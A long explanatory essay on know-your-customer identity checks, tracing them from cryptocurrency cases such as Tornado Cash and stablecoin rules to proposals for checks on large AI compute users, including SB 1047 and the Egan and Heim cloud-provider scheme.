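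The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users in November 2024. The sanctions rested on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. They concluded that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could keep anyone, including the North Koreans, from using them. The Treasury had also argued that the programs were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. The court rejected this because a contract needs a second party and the programs were tools rather than services. It acknowledged that criminals could exploit such software but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

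The ruling did not protect the developers. A Dutch court had already convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals" by its nature and design, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

Storm, another co-founder, went on trial in New York in 2025. His lawyers argued that he never controlled users' money and could not stop hackers from using the software. Prosecutors pointed to what he and his partners still ran, including a website that made the software easier to use. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*.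 The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

The conviction does not require programmers to identify everyone who uses their software. FinCEN's 2019 guidance exempts people who only supply anonymising software from the rules for money transmitters. The jury convicted Storm under a different part of the law, which forbids a business from transmitting money it knows comes from crime, whether or not it has a licence. But if the verdict stands, a developer who keeps running part of a service after learning that criminals use it will take a serious risk.

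The case was still open in late 2026. Prosecutors asked in March to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in August the judge postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

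### Stablecoins and the 2026 proposal

Stablecoins also move on blockchains, but most have a company in charge. The issuer takes in a dollar, creates a token worth a dollar, and pays the dollar back when someone returns the token. The GENIUS Act of 2025 treats approved issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions that must follow the Bank Secrecy Act and run customer identification programs.

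On 22 June 2026 the Treasury and the banking regulators proposed identity rules for stablecoin issuers in FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). Issuers would have nearly the same duties to collect, verify and keep customers' details that banks have had under section 326 since 2003.

The important difference is who counts as a customer. The proposal counts people who have a "formal relationship" with the issuer, such as those who buy tokens from it, redeem tokens with it or pay it to store them. People who only receive tokens from somebody else are not customers, even though the issuer's smart contract processes every transfer.

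Suppose Carol buys $200 of stablecoins at an exchange and sends $50 to Dan's self-hosted wallet, and Dan spends them at a shop. The issuer would not have to identify Carol, Dan or the shop. The exchange would probably know Carol, because it has its own duties as a money transmitter, but nobody would have to identify Dan. If Dan instead redeemed his tokens with the issuer for dollars, he could become its customer and have to identify himself. The regulators asked for comments on whether the rule should treat people differently if they only want to redeem tokens.

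Many issuers deal directly with only a few large firms, mostly exchanges, which then supply everyone else, so an issuer's customer files may contain few ordinary users. FinCEN and the other regulators thought it would be "nearly impossible" for issuers to identify every recipient, and that requiring it could cripple the industry. A smart contract does not collect the information needed to verify someone's identity, and issuers would have to check people all over the world. The regulators still asked whether the rule should cover some later transfers, and took comments until 21 August.

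The regulators also discussed digital credentials that let people prove who they are without revealing anything else, an idea close to Chaum's. An issuer could accept one to verify a customer, but would still have to collect the customer's name, address and identification number. Customers would therefore not be anonymous, though they could avoid handing over a copy of a passport.

The issuer can still act against later recipients. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders, such as a warrant to seize tokens. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that a separate proposal from April 2026 would extend some duties to transfers between other people, because most crime involving stablecoins occurs there. An issuer can freeze the tokens at an address without knowing whose address it is. Dan could therefore lose the use of his money even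 though no one had ever asked for his name, and he might have to identify himself to get it back.

### Reaching people who use no intermediary

In each of these cases, officials first looked for an intermediary business that could identify its customers and turn some away. This approach was hardest to apply to self-hosted wallets, because their users can pay each other without an intermediary.

In December 2020 FinCEN proposed a rule that would have made banks and money transmitters verify customers' identities and file reports when the customers dealt with self-hosted wallets, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. For larger payments, the firms would also have needed the other party's name and address. The rule would not have covered payments between two self-hosted wallets. In 2023 FinCEN proposed another rule,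 using its section 311 powers to demand records and reports on transactions that involved mixing. This rule too would have applied to financial firms, since FinCEN could not make a smart contract file reports.

FinCEN (2026) formally withdrew both proposals on 5 October, although Troutman Pepper had reported in August 2024 that the wallet proposal had ended. FinCEN cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and did not call the rules unworkable, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that such rules must fail. A later administration could revive the proposals.

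The Tornado Cash case is better evidence that a system without an intermediary is harder to reach. The government imposed sanctions and won a conviction against a developer, but the software kept running throughout, and neither action could add identity checks to it. Even so, people who use such systems usually need an exchange or an issuer to get ordinary money, a weakness May had also noticed in offshore digital banks. The reach of identity rules therefore depends on how much people can do without a regulated company. Training a very large AI model without one, whether a cloud provider or a chip supplier, is much harder than sending a payment.

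## How AI safety advocates came to support identity checks on compute

Researchers who study the risks of AI noticed this dependence on a few suppliers before they proposed identity checks. In August 2022 two groups sent evidence to a UK government review of the country's need for computing power. Heim and Anderljung (2022) wrote *Future of Compute Review* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. They suggested that if the government gave academics computing time, applicants for larger amounts should face extra review of how responsibly they worked. In *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) asked the government to monitor how AI developers in general used compute. They argued that compute is easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent because it is easy to measure and a few firms supply it. Two of the five authors worked for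 Anthropic.

### The first requests, in 2023

The panel for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) published its report on 6 March 2023. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained that the report spent one short paragraph on the risks of AI and made no recommendations about them. They suggested, among other things, that compute providers should have "Know Your Customer" processes for very large amounts of AI compute, which might include checking customers against blacklists or investigating whether their computing would contribute to human rights abuses. They compared the idea to the identity rules for banks, and expected it to affect only "a handful of customers".

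The response has no date but was probably the first of the 2023 requests. The signatories did not specify what information a provider should collect, and a provider that investigated human rights abuses would need to know what its customers were doing as well as who they were. Heim and Anderljung signed, but Whittlestone and colleagues gave their own views, not GovAI's. Another signatory, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI.

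On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most powerful experiments for at least six months. Three weeks later it published recommendations for governments in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It wanted developers to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of compute, and chips that would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. It also wanted large cloud providers and companies that sell AI hardware in bulk to run know-your-customer checks, partly because some Chinese companies had got around the United States' 2022 restrictions on chip exports by renting chips in the cloud.

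Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too little. In a TIME article that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI, and to cap the compute anyone could use for training. Governments and militaries would not be exempt, and the cap would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted governments to track every GPU sold, and to be less afraid of "a shooting conflict between nations" than of someone breaking the ban.

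Yudkowsky's proposed ceiling on training is stricter than a know-your-customer rule and has a different purpose. A bank identifies people so that it can serve most of them and refuse a few. If nobody may train above the ceiling, a government mainly needs to know where the chips are, and the buyer's name helps it find them. Yudkowsky was an early advocate of controls on compute, but he was not asking for bank-style checks on cloud customers.

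### Microsoft's licensed data centers

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI*, in May 2023. It proposed requiring licences for developers of the most capable models and for the data centers where they tested or deployed those models. Data center operators might tell a regulator about large amounts of computing that looked like a training run. Microsoft also adapted the know-your-customer principle from banking. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning they could use only licensed data centers. For sensitive uses, the operator would also have to know the customers who used the finished model.

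The second duty could affect far more people than a check on training, since one model may have millions of users. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the idea to a Senate subcommittee that September. *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023) calls it "KY3C", for knowing one's customer, cloud and content. Smith conceded that lawmakers still had to work out how to balance it against privacy and freedom of expression, but thought they could if they regulated only the riskiest uses.

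Microsoft had a commercial interest in how governments regulated data centers. It sold cloud computing and had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 GPUs, exclusively for OpenAI. Under Microsoft's plan, other developers would have to rent from a licensed company such as Microsoft or build a data center that met the same standards. Large companies can usually afford to meet such standards more easily than small ones, so the plan might have protected Microsoft from competition. It would also have imposed real duties on Microsoft, and there is no evidence of which mattered more to the company.

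The safety groups had no cloud business to protect, but they had some ties to industry, as the signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI staff show. Those two companies mostly bought computing power, so a check on customers would have applied to them. An employee's signature is weak evidence of what the employer will support. OpenAI opposed the 2024 California bill, though that bill contained much more than customer checks.

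### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the political arm of a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Most of the bill put safety duties on developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a large computing cluster. An analysis for the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* debate described the operators' duties as "know your customer" requirements.

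The bill defined a "covered model" partly by its training, which had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024). On the figures given earlier for a 2023 chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at about $1.40 an hour. If prices fell below that, a run of that size would no longer meet the cost threshold.

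Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an operator had duties whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, even if the customer was doing something else with it. The operator would have to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number;
- record how the customer paid, including a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet address;
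- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection and administrative action;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines on which the customer was training or running models.

Operators would keep the records of these checks for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request. The rules covered both American and foreign customers, whereas the federal proposal of January 2024 covered only foreigners. In this respect SB 1047 was closer to the bank rules.

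It was milder in other ways. A bank must report suspicious customers on its own initiative, but a cluster operator only had to answer when the attorney general asked. The section did not mention beneficial owners, so a company could have given its name without revealing who controlled it. Operators could ask corporate customers for a company contact rather than a named employee, which would have kept some personal information out of the files, though the connection logs might still have shown when and where a company's engineers worked. The penalty for an operator's first violation was at most $50,000, which was 0.05 percent of the cost of the cheapest run that counted.

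The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

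These objections concerned the choice of models, not customers' privacy, so the veto is poor evidence of what Newsom thought of the identity checks. But operators would have had to use the same threshold to determine which customers to check. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, checking only the largest customers misses part of the danger.

### Identity checks as part of a "pause button"

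SB 1047 required cluster operators to have an off switch, but its section on operators did not specify when they would have to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focused mainly on the power to stop training. It described a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt training above a set amount of compute. The paper came from a group of mostly independent researchers and a member of the campaign group PauseAI.

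Identity checks are one of eleven mechanisms in the plan. Customers who want more compute than the threshold would have to prove who they are, document their project and show that it complies with safety rules. The provider would check them against international sanctions lists, log what they do and report anything suspicious. Governments could combine these checks with a licence, so that only approved customers could get enough compute to train the most advanced models.

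Another mechanism, offline licensing, might be used to enforce a pause. Each chip would have a budget of operations and would stop or slow down severely when the budget ran out. Its owner would then need a new licence from a regulator or an international body. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it to a particular owner, or to everyone if it wanted a general pause. Customer records would therefore help to decide who may use the chips at all, whereas a bank's customer records help investigators after a crime.

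Al Ramiah and colleagues call this a natural extension of know-your-customer rules' "success in finance". That description is generous, given how little laundered money the authorities seize. Their example of strict enforcement, a $1.3 billion fine on TD Bank in 2024, is also an example of a large bank failing badly at the checks. Partial success still helps against money laundering, because each crime that investigators stop is a gain. If a single training run could cause a catastrophe, a system that misses even a few dangerous runs is much less useful. Compute providers might do better than banks because they would have fewer customers to check, but banks' record is not a reason to expect it.

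### The evidence for a link with the cypherpunks

Some evidence suggests that the people who fought identity checks in the 1990s moved in the same circles as those who demanded them in the 2020s, though it doesn't show that they were the same people. Yudkowsky and Finney both had ties to the Extropians. Yudkowsky later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their eleven mechanisms from proposals by MIRI researchers.

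This does not show that anyone changed their mind. Showing that would require an example of someone who opposed identity checks on payments and later supported them for compute. Yudkowsky's membership of the Extropians' list is not evidence of his views on bank regulation, and he could have disagreed with Finney about money from the start. Finney and May both died before the proposals appeared.

The documented history is short and mostly involves the same people contributing to successive documents. Whittlestone and Avin signed both the 2022 evidence and the 2023 response. Heim signed the GovAI evidence and the response, then wrote the detailed scheme for cloud providers with Janet Egan. The Future of Life Institute cited the 2022 evidence as a model for monitoring compute. When these writers explained why providers should identify customers, they pointed to banks and export controls, and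 did not mention Chaum, ecash or the cypherpunks. They took their model from the regulators the cypherpunks had opposed, apparently without considering the cypherpunks' objections to it.

The arguments share some common ground, whether or not anyone borrowed them. May held that nobody should stop a technology in advance, but he once made an exception for nuclear and biological weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues base part of their plan on the treaties that control nuclear and chemical weapons. A cypherpunk who put advanced AI in the same class as these weapons could consistently support limits on training and still defend anonymous cash.

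Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, compared AI chip regulation with financial surveillance in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He was defending Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to register AI chips and limit training together, against critics who had called it a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that his bank already knew who had sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and that people had laughed at the cryptocurrency movement for trying to change this. He found it bizarre to accept such monitoring of everyone's spending but object to inspections of data centers.

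His comparison is effective only against critics who accept identity checks at banks. A cypherpunk might object to both kinds of check, and the existence of one intrusive system doesn't in itself justify building another. The comparison also suggests that the cypherpunks' arguments survive more clearly among opponents of compute controls than among supporters.

### Why compute might be different from money

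The best reason to think that identity checks on compute need not repeat what banks do is that very few organisations need 10²⁶ operations, and most of those are companies. Almost everybody needs a bank account, and a list of personal payments reveals much more about someone's private life than a company's compute account does.

One difficulty is that the largest customers are already well known. In 2026, as Alexander recounts, the US government briefly banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. The government did not need a cloud provider's customer records to know who had trained the model. Identity checks would be more useful for finding developers who hide, for example by using a shell company or splitting a training run among many accounts. To detect split runs, providers would have to check smaller customers too.

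Some supporters want a much lower threshold. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of AI chip from Nvidia. Eight of these chips would take roughly 990 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is deliberately very cautious, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it would hamper some people with interesting projects. Nine chips would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would still not affect most people, but it would affect far more than a handful of customers.

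A second difference is that nobody can copy a chip the way the cypherpunks copied software, and the largest training runs need big data centers and a great deal of electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says governments could probably identify and monitor all the relevant data centers. Alexander adds that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models. Plan A estimates that training a leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret.

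This advantage may not last. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which chips trained a model about as well with roughly a hundredth of the usual communication between them. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Once training ends, the finished model is a file, and Microsoft pointed out that moving it across borders is "trivial". Governments would then have trouble stopping its spread, as they did with the cypherpunks' software.

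Some people in the safety community think supporters of the physical argument also underestimate the loss of privacy. Supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track closely without much effect on daily life. But uranium has few uses, and a government can control it without monitoring what people do with the electricity it generates. AI chips can run almost any kind of program, so somebody would have to look at what customers are computing to separate dangerous work from the rest. The critics know of no way to do this without invading everyone else's privacy. A simple identity check avoids this problem, but it reveals only who rented the chips.

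The third argument is that someone who trains a dangerous model endangers people who had no say, whereas two people who make an anonymous payment have usually both agreed to it. Bank rules are also meant to protect third parties, such as the victims of kidnappers and terrorists, but a dangerous model could harm far more people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if governments set the limit on chips too high, "everyone dies". For those who believe this, preventing that outcome easily justifies inconveniencing a few thousand chip owners. But that conclusion depends on how likely the catastrophe is, as does the case for much harsher measures than identity checks.

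Controls can also harm third parties. Some of the same critics fear that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute could make authoritarian rule permanent, especially while democracies are already weakening. They think this risk may be greater than the one the controls would prevent. Some still accept know-your-customer rules and certain export controls, and oppose only the more severe plans.

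Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that power may become concentrated anyway if one company or government wins an uncontrolled race. Plan A would instead spread roughly equal capability among 10 to 15 companies in several countries. It would also ban new models that anyone can download, and require companies to publish their research so that others could build similar models. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

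## The Egan and Heim proposal for cloud providers

Most of the requests in 2023 gave identity checks on compute only a sentence or two. That October, Janet Egan, a graduate student at Harvard on leave from the Australian prime minister's department, and Lennart Heim of GovAI published a scheme setting out what a cloud provider would have to do. They defended it in December in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to BIS. The following March, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) extended the proposed role of cloud providers from identifying customers to helping the government enforce rules on AI.

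### Renting out compute instead of selling chips

Chinese companies could get around the 2022 US restrictions on chip exports by renting the chips in the cloud, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have stopped this. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because they expected it to send customers to other countries' clouds and encourage China to develop its own chips. They also thought a government has more control over computing power its companies rent out than over chips they sell.

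A seller loses control of a chip on delivery. The buyer can pass it on, use it for anything, or combine it with others in a large cluster. A cloud provider keeps the chip and supplies only computing time. It already measures each customer's use for billing, and it can limit or end that use at any time. If a laboratory renting 500 chips asks for 30,000, the provider knows before the increase happens, whereas perhaps nobody would know if the laboratory bought the chips in small batches from several dealers.

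Egan and Heim therefore wanted to deny large amounts of compute only to organisations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. Other Chinese customers could keep their access, and the government could cut them off later if the models turned out to be dangerous. They reasoned in their comment to BIS that American developers would reach each new generation of models first, so the US government would learn of the dangers before anyone else could train a similar model. BIS chose a stricter course in November 2026, when it began to require licences for some remote access.

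Ending a customer's access only helps during the training run, because afterwards the customer can download the finished model and use it elsewhere. The plan therefore needs an American lead long enough for officials to notice a danger and act. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives one indication of that lead, reporting that in October 2026 the best model anyone could download, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

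### The checks, from order to report

Suppose a start-up called Larch wants to train a large model on rented chips. The provider would first have to work out whether Larch will cross the compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. By December they supported the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order on AI. That threshold would cover the next generation of models but none that already existed.

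Customers may not know their total in advance, so the provider would count their chip-hours as they used them and warn them at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If Larch reached the threshold before passing the identity check, the provider would cut it off. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips normally has to order them in advance through a sales team. In 2023, even customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

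Larch then has to give its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and governing documents, and list its directors, senior managers and board members. For its key staff and beneficial owners, it also has to give full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and the numbers of official identity documents. A bank has to collect only four items to open a personal account. Under the scheme, cloud providers would check far fewer customers than banks do, but collect more information about the people behind each one.

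The provider checks these details against government registers. Egan and Heim hoped that a national register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind a shell company. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting to the register, so a provider would now have to rely more on what those companies say about their owners.

Larch also tells the provider in general terms what it will use the compute for, and names anyone it will rent some of the compute to. The provider watches for use that doesn't match this description. If Larch says it will run a finished model for its users, for example, the provider would expect a steady flow of answers to many internet addresses, with less traffic at night. In training, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results with one another and send little outside. If Larch's traffic looks like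 training, the provider asks for an explanation.

Providers would also share information, so that Larch could not avoid the check by renting a little from each of them. US competition law may restrict such exchanges, and Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what was legal. They suggested a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If 40 companies are close to the threshold at one provider and only Larch is also a heavy user at another, the providers learn only about Larch. The technique works only if Larch uses the same identity with both providers, or if both have traced its different names to the same owner.

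Finally, the provider reports Larch to the government if it matches a "high-risk" profile. The suggested criteria include a sanctions listing, unclear funding, and strong links to a "country of concern", such as a director affiliated with a research institution there. A start-up could match the profile because its chief scientist holds a visiting post in Beijing, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

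Another criterion is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models. This would often flag well-known companies, since Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Egan and Heim wanted information about these companies too, because they hoped the scheme would warn the government of sudden advances in AI as well as suspicious customers.

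### What the provider does not see

The provider would rely on the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are connected, most of which it knows from the order, so it would not have to look at Larch's code or data. Egan and Heim argued that controlling compute this way requires no trade-off with privacy. Their claim is fair with respect to Larch's files, but the scheme does involve a privacy trade-off over the home addresses of Larch's owners.

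The government could find out who is training a model and roughly how large the run is, but not what the model will be able to do. The provider would also find it hard to confirm the purpose Larch gave. Some providers even sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

Heim and colleagues examined how much a provider could infer without looking at a customer's work directly. In one experiment, researchers recorded technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Software then identified, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten types of AI model each job involved. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial cloud. A customer could also try to disguise its work, though this would usually make it slower and more expensive.

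Even 95 percent accuracy may not be good enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs above the threshold, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of jobs of either kind. It would catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 harmless jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to ask the customer and investigate before reporting anything to a regulator.

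Egan and Heim also hoped that confidential computing could eventually help regulators. A protected part of the chip would sign a statement about what it had run, such as a particular safety test, and keep everything else secret. Chaum's anonymous credentials also prove one fact and hide the rest, but here everyone would know the customer's name. In March 2024 nobody had fully tested the technique for this purpose.

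### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

Egan and Heim mainly wanted to find out who was using large amounts of compute. Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four jobs: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by limiting or refusing compute. They compared providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities for the government and stop some from boarding.

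A provider could hold most of a customer's usage data and disclose it to the government only when it receives a warrant or has good reason to suspect a violation. Very large training runs might require an automatic report. Before letting such a run begin, the provider could also ask Larch to prove that it had notified the government.

Parts of the proposal would need new laws. Biden's order based its rules on cloud customers on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, but Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify large American customers too, since an American company could also train a dangerous model. They also found no explicit authority for making a provider stop a training run because of what the model might do later.

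The scheme keeps most of the banks' duties but changes when they apply and how much they reveal:

| Duty of a bank | Equivalent in Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|
| Identify everyone who opens an account | Identify customers who approach or exceed the threshold |
| Verify identity within a reasonable time after opening the account | Verify identity before the customer crosses the threshold, or end access |
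| Identify owners of 25 percent or more of a company | Identify the same owners, plus directors, managers and board members |
| Understand what the account is for | Get a general description of the project |
| Monitor individual payments | Monitor the amount and broad pattern of computing |
| Report transactions that seem suspicious | Report customers who match a profile set by the government |
| Keep the report secret from the customer | No equivalent |

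Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted regulators to show early that they would impose substantial fines, and perhaps to reward employees who reported violations. They expected the scheme to cost much less than the bank rules because it would apply to so few customers.

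### How many customers would qualify

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, if the chips work at 40 percent of their rated speed. With 20,000 chips, it would take about 145 days and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan's example of 48,000 chips for 60 days uses the same number of chip-hours, but costs about $350 million because they assumed $5 per chip-hour. Heim and colleagues later put the requirement at 60,000 chips for 90 days, which seems too high because even at the 34 percent efficiency they assumed, that many H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

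Two dollars an hour is too low for 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 percent as demand for AI surged. By mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated that month). The run would cost about $190 million at $2.74 an hour and $415 million at Amazon's price.

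Newer chips don't change the cost much. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), gave a September price of $6.75 an hour for Nvidia's B200. That chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 for this kind of work, so the run would still cost around $200 million.

Few organisations can spend this much on training one model. Heim and Egan put the number at fewer than a dozen in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) similarly forecasts a median of 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. One company may train several of these models, so there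 would be fewer customers than models.

But neither forecast includes customers who use as much compute for something other than training. Epoch AI put Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of a threshold run in less than two days. A provider that counted every chip-hour would also flag companies that only run other people's models on a large scale. Without a time limit on the count, a customer that kept 10,000 chips busy would reach 69 million chip-hours in under ten months, whatever it used them for.

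If the threshold were a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, providers would have to investigate universities, small start-ups and many customers who had never trained a model. A run of that size takes 69,000 chip-hours, which eight H100s can supply in a year for about $190,000 at October's transaction price. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above this level, and developers had probably left others unpublished. Egan and Heim's case that the scheme would be a small burden therefore depends on a high threshold.

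### Companies that own their data centers

xAI trained Grok-3 in its own data center in Memphis, so the first model above 10²⁶ would not have triggered a check on any cloud customer. Google and Meta also have their own data centers. Egan and Heim had foreseen this and suggested that the scheme might later require companies to monitor and record their own use.

The government can find out who owns Google's data centers without an identity check. But a developer that uses its own chips has the only record of how much compute it used, whereas a cloud provider would have an independent record if the developer rented. Heim and colleagues saw a similar problem in the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and Amazon, because both partners benefit from rapid progress and might agree to send a false report. They proposed inspections, a scheme for whistleblowers and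 possibly limits on such partnerships.

An independent record would be useful because outsiders can only roughly estimate a model's training compute. When Epoch AI inferred it from models' test scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model may or may not have passed the threshold. A provider's billing records could narrow that range considerably.

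Biden's order, which President Trump later revoked, tried to cover private data centers by making owners report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That limit was too high to find everyone capable of a threshold run, because a cluster just below it, working at 40 percent efficiency, could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The cloud scheme would therefore be most useful for finding a little-known company that can afford to rent tens of thousands of chips but not to build a data center for them. Covering the largest developers would also require inspections or something similar.

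### Work divided among providers

Banks already deal with customers who split a large transaction to stay below a reporting limit. A developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues replied that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of the next run below it, and few providers have that much capacity.

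This is a good reply for a run far above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it would only need to be split between two providers. Splitting the work slows it down because the chips have to exchange results over longer distances, though this is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Google and OpenAI had no reason to hide this from whoever ran the clusters, so these cases are evidence that divided training works, but not that it can be done secretly.

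Heim and Egan wanted providers to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute customers in each region were renting. An unexpected rise in smaller rentals from one country might mean that someone was splitting up a large run. These totals need not include names. But providers would also tell one another about customers approaching the threshold, and to do that reliably they would have to verify those customers' identities. Measures against splitting therefore tend to extend identity checks to customers below the threshold, who were supposed to be exempt.

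### Foreign clouds

Developers could also rent from a provider outside the United States. In 2023 Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had enough power for a large training run, though only a minority had AI chips. US technology companies owned most of them, and the United States still has by far the largest share of AI compute. Strict American rules would therefore cover much of the market at first, but Egan and Heim worried that the rules would gradually drive customers elsewhere.

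Egan and Heim proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks' customer checks. The United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refused to take part, much as section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets it restrict access to dollars.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged that governments would find it harder to cooperate on rules for cloud providers than on rules for banks. Most governments want to stop terrorists from raising money, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some might attract business with weaker rules, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Threatening to withhold chips could also hurt American chip makers, and would work only while the United States and its allies made the best chips.

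### Whether compute still tracks capability

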